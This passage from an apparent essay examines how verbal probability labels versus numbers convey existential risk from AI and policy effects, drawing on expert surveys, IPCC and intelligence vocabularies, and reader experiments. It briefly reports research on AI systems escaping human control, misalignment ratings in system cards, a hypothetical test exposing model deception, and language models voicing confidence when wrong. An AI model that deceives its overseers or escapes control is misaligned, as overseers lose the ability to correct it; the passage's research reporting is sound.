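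Kilian and colleagues suggest that fewer people answered the impact questions because those required more speculation and value judgments. If so, experts may find it harder to rate a condition's effect than its likelihood, even in words. But a comment under the forum post *survey on ai existential risk scenarios*, apparently from someone running the same survey, mentions a shorter version that asked only about likelihood, so some of the difference in response numbers may come from people choosing that version.

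### Words for severity, numbers for probability

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), combined defined words with numbers. It covered 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' anonymous ratings and reasons.

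For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The difference between the two answers estimates the policies' effect in percentage points, although the catastrophic level covers much more than existential catastrophes.

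The "catastrophic" category in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* is broad. It covers harm that kills more than a million people, causes at least $100 billion in financial losses, or causes a global loss of privacy. The scale also has a gap. "Severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct category to choose. Saeri and colleagues had raised the lower limit for "catastrophic" after learning that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

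The probabilities of catastrophic harm fell considerably under pragmatic mitigations. The table lists four of the risks with the highest expected severity and the changes, calculated from the published averages.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about −10 points | about −44% |
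| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about −9 points | about −43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | about −7 points | about −39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about −10 points | about −58% |

In the experts' estimates, mitigations lowered the risks from dangerous capabilities and from competitive dynamics (companies or countries racing to develop AI) by about the same number of percentage points, but this was a much larger share of the risk from competitive dynamics. Readers could not have seen this difference if the experts had called both changes a "substantial reduction".

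Saeri and colleagues also number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and report averages. These lose some of the same information, so someone concerned mainly with the worst outcomes would learn little from them. Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have an average severity of 3.49, although their probabilities of catastrophe differ by about five points. False information has a similar average, 3.44, but its probability of catastrophe is 12.8%.

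The weakness of the study's effect estimates is that nobody specified the policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. One expert might have had mandatory licensing in mind and another voluntary guidelines, and both answers went into the same average. The estimates suggest that these experts consider the risks reducible, but a minister couldn't use them to predict what any particular law would achieve. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, have fairly specific measures but no estimate of how much each would do.

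Even the general conclusion needs some caution. The experts may have given larger reductions for some risks because they find those risks easier to address, or only because a probability of 21.5% can fall further than one of 10%. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

The same experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, from "not at all" to "extremely" vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus if 90% of the answers were within one step of the median. This rule is looser in the middle of the scale, where three of the five answers qualify, than at either end, where two do. Yet the experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". If ratings of policies follow the same pattern, experts could disagree a good deal about a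 policy with a median rating of "mild reduction".

### Labels for the risk from an AI system

AI companies also use words to rate the risk from their own products. In July 2026, Anthropic rated overall alignment risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety report published with a new model). In September 2026, it rated misalignment risk "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. "Alignment risk" and "misalignment risk" both refer roughly to the risk of harm from an AI system acting on goals that its developers didn't intend. The ratings are levels of risk rather than change categories, so a reader has to compare the two cards to find a change.

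If both labels belong to the same scale and cover the same harms, Anthropic judged the newer model to be riskier. They may not cover the same harms, because "overall alignment risk" could include more than "misalignment risk" does. The higher risk rating is fairly credible, since a company has commercial reasons to choose the more reassuring label.

A change of label doesn't show how much the risk rose, and a rise that leaves the label unchanged can matter much more than one that changes it. If "very low" meant a probability of serious harm below 0.1%, and "low" meant 0.1% to 1% (these ranges are invented, not Anthropic's), the label would change if the probability rose from 0.09% to 0.11%, a negligible increase. It would also change if the probability rose ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. But a rise from 0.11% to 0.9% would leave the label at "low", although in percentage points it is about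 forty times the rise from 0.09% to 0.11%.

A higher label may also reflect better knowledge rather than a more dangerous model. If a new test developed between July and September had revealed a kind of deception that earlier tests missed, Anthropic's researchers would have had reason to raise their estimate for Opus 5 as well. The published labels would then differ because the tests had improved, even if the models were equally dangerous. Readers can check for this only if the company rates the older model again using the new evidence.

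The two labels also provide little evidence about whether any safety policy worked, because the models differ in what they can do, and possibly in how people use them and in their safeguards.

Calling a risk's probability "low" also doesn't mean that the risk is acceptable. Under the invented ranges, a 0.5% probability of an accident that kills a million people would count as "low", but the expected toll is 5,000 deaths. Whether a regulator should tolerate that depends on the model's value and the cost of making it safer, neither of which a probability label measures.

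Some labels describe the evidence instead of the probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines whether AI systems could escape human control, using labels that depend on the quality of the evidence and on whether it supports or counts against the risk. "Highly plausible" requires high-quality evidence for the risk, and high-quality evidence against it leads to "highly implausible". The strongest rating for any of the properties examined was "weakly plausible".

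A rating of "weakly plausible" summarises the state of the evidence, as the cancer agency's classes for processed meat and cigarettes do. Someone who accepts the rating could put the probability at 10% or at 0.01%, but a policymaker could easily take "weakly plausible" to mean "improbable".

A single scale can also mix evidence with probability. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) includes instructions, apparently written for language models acting as judges, for rating the plausibility of harmful scenarios set in 2029 from 1.0 to 5.0. The instructions define plausibility as likelihood, but the score descriptions mostly concern how well supported a scenario is. A score of 2.0 means the mechanism is weak or unsupported, and 4.0 means the scenario is consistent with observed trends. The judges must score to one decimal place, although the descriptions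 give no basis for choosing 3.4 over 3.7. If a scenario's score fell from 3.7 to 3.4 when a policy was added, the change would look like a measured reduction in risk, but it could equally mean that the judges found the version with the policy slightly less well explained.

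## How people read probability words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan "a fair chance" of success, meaning about 30%, but President Kennedy took the phrase to mean good odds. The invasion failed within three days.

"Fair" can mean "moderate" or "fairly good", and Kennedy couldn't tell which the chiefs meant. A written 30% might not have stopped the invasion, because presidents sometimes have reasons to accept a low chance of success, but he would have known that his military advisers expected it to fail. Such misunderstandings can also spread because, as Dhami (2018) points out in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, agencies rely on one another's earlier reports. If one analyst reads a phrase too strongly, the next may repeat the misreading as an established judgment.

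Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national intelligence estimates, tried to fix the problem at its source. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, begins with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer says that there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that it is "possible" that the country will develop it into a strategic base. The runway is a fact and "almost certainly" gives high odds, but "possible" gives no odds at all. Kent proposed that analysts use a few phrases with agreed meanings:

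| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Most estimates of existential risk would fall at or below the bottom of this scale. If a policy cut a risk from 12% to 2%, the event would be described as "almost certainly not" going to happen both before and after. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI is below the range of the lowest phrase. Kent's colleagues did not adopt his proposal, but intelligence agencies later adopted similar official lists.

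A well-known chart shows that 23 officers gave the same probability phrases different percentages. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, credit Kent with the survey. But a news item, *How probable is 'probable'?*, describes the participants as NATO officers and the chart as "inspired by" Kent's work, so he may not have run the survey himself. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey in which people generally agreed about "probable" and some of its equivalents but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

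### Measuring what a word means

The simplest way to measure the meaning of a probability word is to ask people which number fits it best. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, did this with 149 people in the UK, using five phrases from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports.

| Phrase | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
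| Exceptionally unlikely | 5% | 10% | 17 points | 0% and 95% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 27% | 12 points | 0% and 80% |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 47% | 12 points | 2% and 100% |
| Likely | 70% | 69% | 11 points | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 95% | 92% | 12 points | 20% and 100% |

Some of the extreme answers, such as 95% for "exceptionally unlikely", are presumably mistakes. The typical answers are sensible, and for the three middle phrases they are close to what a speaker would probably mean. But the standard deviation for "likely" is 11 points, so one ordinary reader may take it as 60% and another as 80%.

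The result for "exceptionally unlikely" matters most for existential risk. The IPCC uses the phrase for probabilities of up to 1%, but the median reader took it to mean 5%. If a superforecaster used the phrase for a risk of 0.38%, that reader would think the risk was 13 times as high. An error of four or five percentage points hardly matters for most forecasts, but it is larger than the AI experts' median estimate of 3%.

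"Possible" is even less informative. People use and interpret it to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) used "unlikely" in a story about a company's shares and asked participants what percentage best captured its meaning. The average was 48%, almost twice as high as in Bodenberger and Thommes's experiment with lottery tickets. Collins and Mandel aren't sure why. Some participants may have given the probability that the shares would *not* rise, which would pull the average towards 50%.

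Asking for one number also hides that a word can fit many numbers. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and his colleagues measured this with membership functions, which score every probability from 0 to 1 for how well a word describes it. Participants saw pairs of spinners, on which the size of a coloured area showed the probability, and judged how much better the word fitted one spinner than the other. The researchers calculated each person's membership function from many such comparisons.

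Here is an invented curve for one reader's use of "unlikely", with $p$ in percent:

$$
\mu(p) =
\begin{cases}
p/15 & \text{for } 0 \le p < 15\\
1 & \text{for } 15 \le p \le 25\\
(45-p)/20 & \text{for } 25 < p \le 45\\
0 & \text{for } p > 45
\end{cases}
$$

For this reader, "unlikely" is a perfect description of 20%. It is also a good description of 12% (a score of 0.8) and of 30% (0.75). If a researcher asked for a single number, the reader might answer 20%, and the researcher would not learn the range of probabilities the word covers.

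Wallsten and his colleagues found that the curves differed a lot between people, but each person's curve was fairly stable. Two people can therefore each use a word consistently and still misunderstand each other.

On this curve, 3% scores 0.2 and 0.38% scores about 0.03, so this reader would consider "unlikely" a poor description of either. A forecaster who calls extinction "unlikely", meaning 3%, is right, but the reader will probably think of a number several times as high.

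### Base rates, severity and language

People interpret the same word as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. A "small chance" of rain suggests a higher number in Manchester than in Cairo. Ulmer and colleagues trace this finding to another 1986 study by Wallsten. They also report that, among equally common events, people interpret a word as a higher probability when the consequences are worse, and cite Weber and Hilton (1990) and Harris and Corner (2011), among others. In one experiment, people thought "possible" meant a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally prevalent.

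Tact could explain this. People soften bad news, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor thinks it is probable. Caution is another plausible explanation, because underestimating the chance of going deaf is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

Human extinction is as severe as an event can be, which should push readers' estimates up, but it has never happened, which should push them down. Experiments on medical conditions can't show which effect is stronger for extinction.

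If severity has the stronger effect, readers could form contradictory beliefs. Suppose a report says that AI is "very unlikely" to kill everyone by 2100 and "very unlikely" to kill at least a tenth of humanity by then. Extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, so it can't be the more probable outcome. But a reader who adjusts for severity might take "very unlikely" to mean 6% for extinction and 4% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

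The severity effect could also distort a policy's apparent benefit, depending on how readers adjust. Suppose a forecaster uses one phrase for a risk of 3% and another for the 1.5% that remains under a policy. If readers double both figures, they will think the risk falls from 6% to 3%, which is the right relative change but twice the absolute change the forecaster meant. If they instead add two percentage points to each figure, they will think it falls from 5% to 3.5%, which is the right absolute change but a cut of 30% instead of 50%. Nobody seems to have tested which adjustment readers make.

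The meaning of probability words also varies between languages. Rakotondravony and colleagues recruited 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. The participants coloured in squares on a ten-by-ten grid to show what 18 expressions meant, and chose expressions to describe grids that were already coloured in. Several translated expressions meant significantly higher or lower probabilities than the English originals. Participants chose similar expressions for chances above 80%, but varied more for middling and low chances. For a 40% chance, the Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 expressions, while the Mandarin speakers used only seven.

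Some of these differences began with the translations. Native speakers fluent in English prepared them, and the final lists gave "likely" as *possible* in French and *möglich* in German, which both normally mean "possible". Translating an international report on existential risk could easily change a forecast in the same way. The experiment can't show how people would interpret words for very small risks, because one square in a grid of 100 is already 1%.

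### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Even if everyone agreed on the number behind a word, the choice of word could still influence them. "There is a small chance that the treatment will work" and "the treatment is unlikely to work" could both describe a 20% chance, but the first makes a listener think about success and the second about failure. The psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality.

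| Probability | Points towards the event | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "Some chance", "a small chance" | "Unlikely", "doubtful" |
| High | "Likely" | "Not entirely certain" |

Adding "because" to each phrase shows the difference. Most speakers would finish "there is a small chance that the treatment will work, because" with a reason for hope, and "the treatment is unlikely to work, because" with a reason for doubt. A doctor who chooses one phrase over the other has in effect given advice, even if they meant only to state the odds.

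Two forecasters who both put the risk from AI at 3% could write "there is a small chance that AI will cause human extinction" or "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction". The first sounds like a reason to act, and the second sounds like a reason to focus on other problems. Similarly, a policy's supporters can say there is "some chance" it will prevent a catastrophe, while opponents who assign the same probability call that "doubtful". The two sides may then seem to disagree about the policy's effect when they disagree only about whether it is worth the cost.

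Numbers aren't entirely neutral either. Teigen and Brun found that people tend to read even a low percentage as emphasizing that the event could happen. "A 3% chance of extinction" may therefore sound more like "a small chance" than "unlikely".

The wording of a change category could also make a policy sound better or worse, though this is an extrapolation from research on probability words. "A mild reduction" and "only a mild reduction" describe the same effect, but the second sounds like an argument against the policy. A fixed scale at least prevents forecasters from adding "only".

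### Credit, blame and implied advice

Directionality also affects how much people trust a forecaster once the outcome is known. Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when an event with a low forecast probability happened, people considered the forecaster more credible if the forecast was "20%" than if it was "unlikely". They tested only forecasts that turned out badly, so the result is weaker evidence for using numbers than it first seemed.

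Collins and Mandel tested good outcomes too, in two online experiments with 258 and 601 participants. Each participant imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser gave either a low forecast for a substantial rise ("unlikely" or "about a 20% chance") or a high one ("likely" or "about a 70% chance"). The second experiment used 25% and 75% instead. Participants read that they had bought the shares if the forecast was high and had not bought them if it was low. They then learned whether the price had risen or fallen, and rated how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser again.

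When the adviser gave a low forecast and the shares rose, advisers who had used a number were more credible than those who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the shares fell, advisers who had said "unlikely" were more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46. For high forecasts, using a number or words made no significant difference.

Collins and Mandel explain this by arguing that "unlikely" amounts to "don't buy", so the adviser gets credit if the shares fall and blame if they rise. "About a 20% chance" is less clear as advice, so the adviser gets less of both. "Likely" and "70%" both mean "buy", which would explain why the choice between words and numbers didn't matter for high forecasts.

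The second experiment supports this. Participants thought the verbal forecasts made the recommendation clearer than the probability, and the numeric forecasts made the probability clearer than the recommendation. Advisers' credibility was closely related to whether they seemed to have given clear advice that turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel controlled for this, the distance between the forecast and the outcome had almost no relation to credibility.

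One limitation is that both experiments used a single story, about making money. Another is that only the numeric versions contained the word "chance", which a reviewer suggested might itself sound encouraging. Collins and Mandel doubt this but did not test it.

If the result does carry over to existential risk, it gives forecasters who want to be trusted a bad incentive to say "unlikely" instead of giving a number. Each year without a catastrophe looks like more of a success for a forecaster who called one "unlikely" than for one who said "3%", even if both had the same probability in mind, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to blame either of them. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts give probabilities as numbers and make any recommendation separately, with reasons.

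### Does the format change decisions?

In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan and told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that the option with the best prospect of success may still be unlikely to succeed. Obama needed to know whether the extra soldiers would raise the chances of success enough to justify sending them. A minister who hears that a policy would bring a "substantial reduction" in existential risk likewise can't tell whether the reduction is large enough to justify the policy.

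Officials often defend such vagueness by arguing that a number would make a guess look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this argument in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. They reasoned that, if the argument is right, decision makers who see numbers might be too willing to approve risky actions, give too much weight to the analyst's view in either direction, or see less need to gather more information.

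The results contradicted the argument. People who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. One plausible reason is that readers think of the other 30% when they see "70%" but easily forget it when they see "likely."

Bodenberger and Thommes studied decisions about money. The 149 people who translated the phrases had first played a game in which the phrases described their odds, and another 51 people played it with percentages. In each of five rounds, a participant drew a lottery ticket that would pay 200 pence if it won, then named the lowest price they would accept for it. The computer made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price, so nobody could gain by misstating their price. Someone who cared only about average winnings would want 150 pence for a ticket with a 75% chance of winning.

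People who read "75%" asked for 154 pence on average for the ticket, and people who read "likely" asked for 140. Some people thought "likely" meant much less than 75%, but the gap remained when Bodenberger and Thommes compared only people who had translated the phrase almost exactly as intended. Adjusted for age and sex, it was 23 pence for "likely" and 75%, and 14 pence for "about as likely as not" and 50%. They suggest that people value the ticket less when the odds are given in words because they dislike ambiguity. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% still doesn't know whether the guess is right.

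This evidence is fairly weak. Only 51 people saw numbers, and neither gap would be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five probability levels. The tickets also offered a gain, whereas existential risk involves loss. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that people avoid ambiguity mainly when they stand to gain and the probability is moderate or high.

Numbers made people less keen on risky actions in one study and more keen on risky tickets in the other, so we can't say in general whether words or numbers make people more cautious.

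Numbers didn't help people weigh very small probabilities. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning 200 pence is worth 2 pence on average. People who read "1%" wanted 75 pence for it, and people who read "exceptionally unlikely" wanted 76. Understanding of probability seemed to matter more than the format. Participants who scored in the top half on a short numeracy test asked for roughly 40 to 60 pence less than those in the bottom quarter. If ministers are like the other participants, replacing words with "from 3% to 2%" may not be enough to make them weigh the risk sensibly.

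### What words are good for

Dhami and Mandel's review found that words are easier than numbers for most speakers. But Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tended to prefer numbers, especially when the consequences were serious.

Social pressure also affects word choice. Ulmer and colleagues report that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. Advisers to a president or minister are in this position, so their hedges may reflect politeness as much as doubt.

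Forecasters can express vagueness with numbers as well as with words. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners usually treat a round number such as 50 as approximate and a number such as 52 as exact. Forecasters can also give a range. In experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, "10%–30%" protected a forecaster's credibility after a surprise, as "20%" did. An expert who thinks a risk is somewhere between 0.5% and 5% may feel that "2%" is too precise and that "very unlikely" is about right. Saying "0.5% to 5%" admits as much doubt as "very unlikely" and also tells the reader how much doubt there is.

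The best experimental argument for using words is that numbers seemed to harm some of the people who made forecasts, even though they seemed to help readers. When Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked participants to judge probabilities, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words. The difference was largest among people whose judgments were worst to begin with.

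Brief training may improve numeric forecasts. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. If experts on existential risk respond the same way, a short training session before the survey would be better than giving up numbers. They might not, because officials can learn from ordinary events how often they are wrong, while experts on existential risk get no such feedback.

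### Probability words in language models

Language models now write and summarise many of the texts that contain probability words, and they don't use these words reliably. In a March 2025 test that Ulmer and colleagues describe, journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT gave wrong answers 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models themselves and found that how they expressed uncertainty varied with the topic and the conversation. In the best cases, the models used strong and weak wording exactly where each was warranted, but in the worst, they used stronger wording when they were more likely to be wrong.

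These results show how models described their own confidence, but a model that summarises a forecast has to put someone else's probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on this task. Each prompt contained 100 simulated risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, for an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

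Most of the models were consistent, usually choosing the same words when given the same figures again, but their calibration was worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured calibration mainly by order. A model lost marks if it used a stronger phrase for a lower probability or left some phrases unused. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. Most of the nine models were small, so the low scores are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

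A model could get a perfect score for order and still choose phrases that were too strong throughout. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' choices with published numerical ranges for the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the others were off by 24 to 41.

The models did much worse at describing how certain a prediction was. None, including GPT-5.4, scored above 0.40, although the best scores rose to between 0.5 and 0.6 when the researchers measured uncertainty differently. The models mostly chose phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whether the estimates were close together or widely spread. Giving them the correct summary figures didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words, not just analysing the numbers. An official who asks a model to summarise forecasts about a policy may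 therefore learn very little from "somewhat uncertain" about how far the forecasters disagree.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. In their own test, they found that high stakes had no consistent effect on the choice of words, but the lowest central probability they used was 5%, well above most of the estimates for extinction from AI.

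## Vocabularies that tie words to numerical ranges

The usual remedy for misread probability words is a published list that gives each word a numerical range. A writer picks the word whose range contains the estimate, and a reader who is unsure what the word means can look it up.

IPCC reports on climate change use the list in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Janzwood points out in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC has not updated this framework since 2010, despite criticism that report authors applied it inconsistently. The IPCC could still introduce a new list with its next assessment. It gave experts until 2 October 2026 to comment on the first draft of the volume on physical science (IPCC, 2026).

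US intelligence analysts have to follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| IPCC | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
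| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% |

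Most of the British figures are approximate, and US analysts can choose a second set of terms, in which "remote" replaces "almost no chance".

The lists have different terms for the same probability. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in a US intelligence report, a "realistic possibility" in a British one and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's ranges overlap by design, so "unlikely" is a correct term for both a 30% risk and a 0.3% risk. The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst who thinks a probability is 7% has to round it to 5% or 10% before choosing a term.

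The UK Government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data and numbers would make them look too precise. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors who have enough information give a probability range, such as 90–95%, instead of words.

Analysts may not use the lists much in practice. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former US analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the Directive 203 framework. The analyst proposes four broad categories instead of seven, which might suit everyday intelligence work but would probably make the scale even coarser for small risks.

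### Whether readers follow the lists

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's list on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could open the IPCC's list by clicking a button. A third saw the IPCC's range printed beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range there.

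People's answers tended to be closer to 50% when the numerical ranges weren't printed. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. Among volunteers who could open the IPCC's list of ranges, only 7.5% gave a range entirely below 10%, and 52% gave one entirely above 10%. Among those without the list, the figures were 4.6% and 51%, so access to the list made almost no difference for this phrase. Most volunteers also put some of the phrases in the wrong order.

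The wording of the sentences may have caused some of these errors. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of them to get enough examples of the low-probability phrases, which produced awkward double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made lay readers' judgments worse. This is a problem for writing about existential risk, because most of the available phrases for small probabilities are negative.

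Printing the range beside the word works better than publishing a separate list. In a summary of this research for the IPCC, Budescu (2016) reports that every sample of the public read the probabilities in IPCC statements as closer to 50% than intended, but that printing the ranges helped greatly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one of the later studies, readers' average consistency with the IPCC's guidelines was 40% when they saw the range in brackets and 27% when they had only a link to the list. They clicked the link about one time in eight.

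Wintle and colleagues then ran their own experiment with Directive 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They showed eight forecasts from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Some participants saw the range in brackets after the probability word, some saw it when they moved the mouse over the word, some had a link to the list of ranges, and some had no ranges.

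The main measure was how far a participant's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader thinks that "very unlikely" means 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19:

$$\frac{15-5}{20-1} \approx 53\%$$

Average agreement was 66% with the range in brackets and 32% with no ranges. The link and the pop-up helped much less. Of the four phrases tested, participants were least consistent about "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely".

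This measure is a little harsh, because a reader who gives 45–55% for a term that means 40–60% scores only 50%. When David Mandel and Daniel Irwin reanalysed the data without that penalty, agreement rose in every format but was still higher with brackets. Even so, 66% agreement is unimpressive when the sentence includes the numerical range.

### What the word adds to the range

If the numerical range conveys most of the meaning, writers might not need the word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the US. Participants first saw NATO's list, which gives 60–90% for "likely" and 10–40% for "unlikely". They then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die, and estimated the probability the analyst had in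 mind.

| What the forecast contained | Best estimate within NATO's range | Best estimate of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% of participants | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

The people who saw only a word had read the list moments earlier, yet their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or very near 50%. The typical participant barely distinguished the two words. The experiment may exaggerate the problem because it used only one story, and the mention of "half" of the civilians in the forecast could have drawn some people to 50%.

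Including the numerical ranges in NATO's list of terms made surprisingly little difference. Some participants in the word-only group saw the terms in order but without their ranges. On two of three measures of agreement, they did not do significantly worse than people who saw the full list.

Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should drop the words and give numbers, as single values or ranges. They cite a 2016 study by Knapp and others about the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks more, and their estimates varied more, when they read "common" together with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the figure.

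Mandel and Irwin also object that when an official range is printed beside a word, readers may take it for the analyst's own margin of error, although it only defines the word. An analyst who is confident that a probability lies between 70% and 75% still has to write "likely (55–80%)". If analysts dropped the words, as *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests, they could use ranges to show how uncertain they are.

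A less drastic proposal is to keep the words and choose better ranges. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built lists of words with ranges based on measurements of what people already take the words to mean. People understood these lists better than the official ones from the IPCC, the US and the UK. Wintle and colleagues built similar lists, placing the boundary between neighbouring phrases at the probability that fits both equally well.

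This approach is unlikely to help with existential risk. One of Wintle and colleagues' methods averaged people's interpretations at steps of five percentage points, so 0.38% and 3% both fall between the first two steps. Even with smaller steps, there might be no suitable phrase. In Bodenberger and Thommes's experiment, the median reader took even "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5%, which leaves few ordinary phrases for lower probabilities.

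### Risks below 5%

The official lists have few terms for the low probabilities that forecasters give for existential risks. For example, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A policy that halved both would lower them to 1.5% and 0.19%.

| List | 3% | After halving: 1.5% | 0.38% | After halving: 0.19% |
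|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| US Directive 203 | Almost no chance | Almost no chance | No term | No term |
| UK yardstick | Remote chance | Remote chance | Remote chance | Remote chance |

None of the lists shows the policy's effect on either group's estimate. The US list has no term for the superforecasters' estimate because its lowest range starts at 1%. On the British list, the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates are both a "remote chance", and a policy that cut the risk from 3% to one in a million would not change the term.

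Printing the official ranges wouldn't solve this, because "almost no chance (1–5%)" would describe the risk both with and without the policy. A forecaster could at least show that the risk falls by giving their own ranges, such as "2.5–3.5% without the policy and 1–2% with it."

This suits most intelligence work, where the difference between a 1% and a 4% chance rarely changes what anyone does. But governments distinguish much smaller probabilities when the stakes are high. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), events generally qualify for Britain's national security risk assessment if evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that they will happen in the next year. Spread evenly over the 78 years from the 2022 tournament to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times that threshold.

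### Steps of a factor of ten

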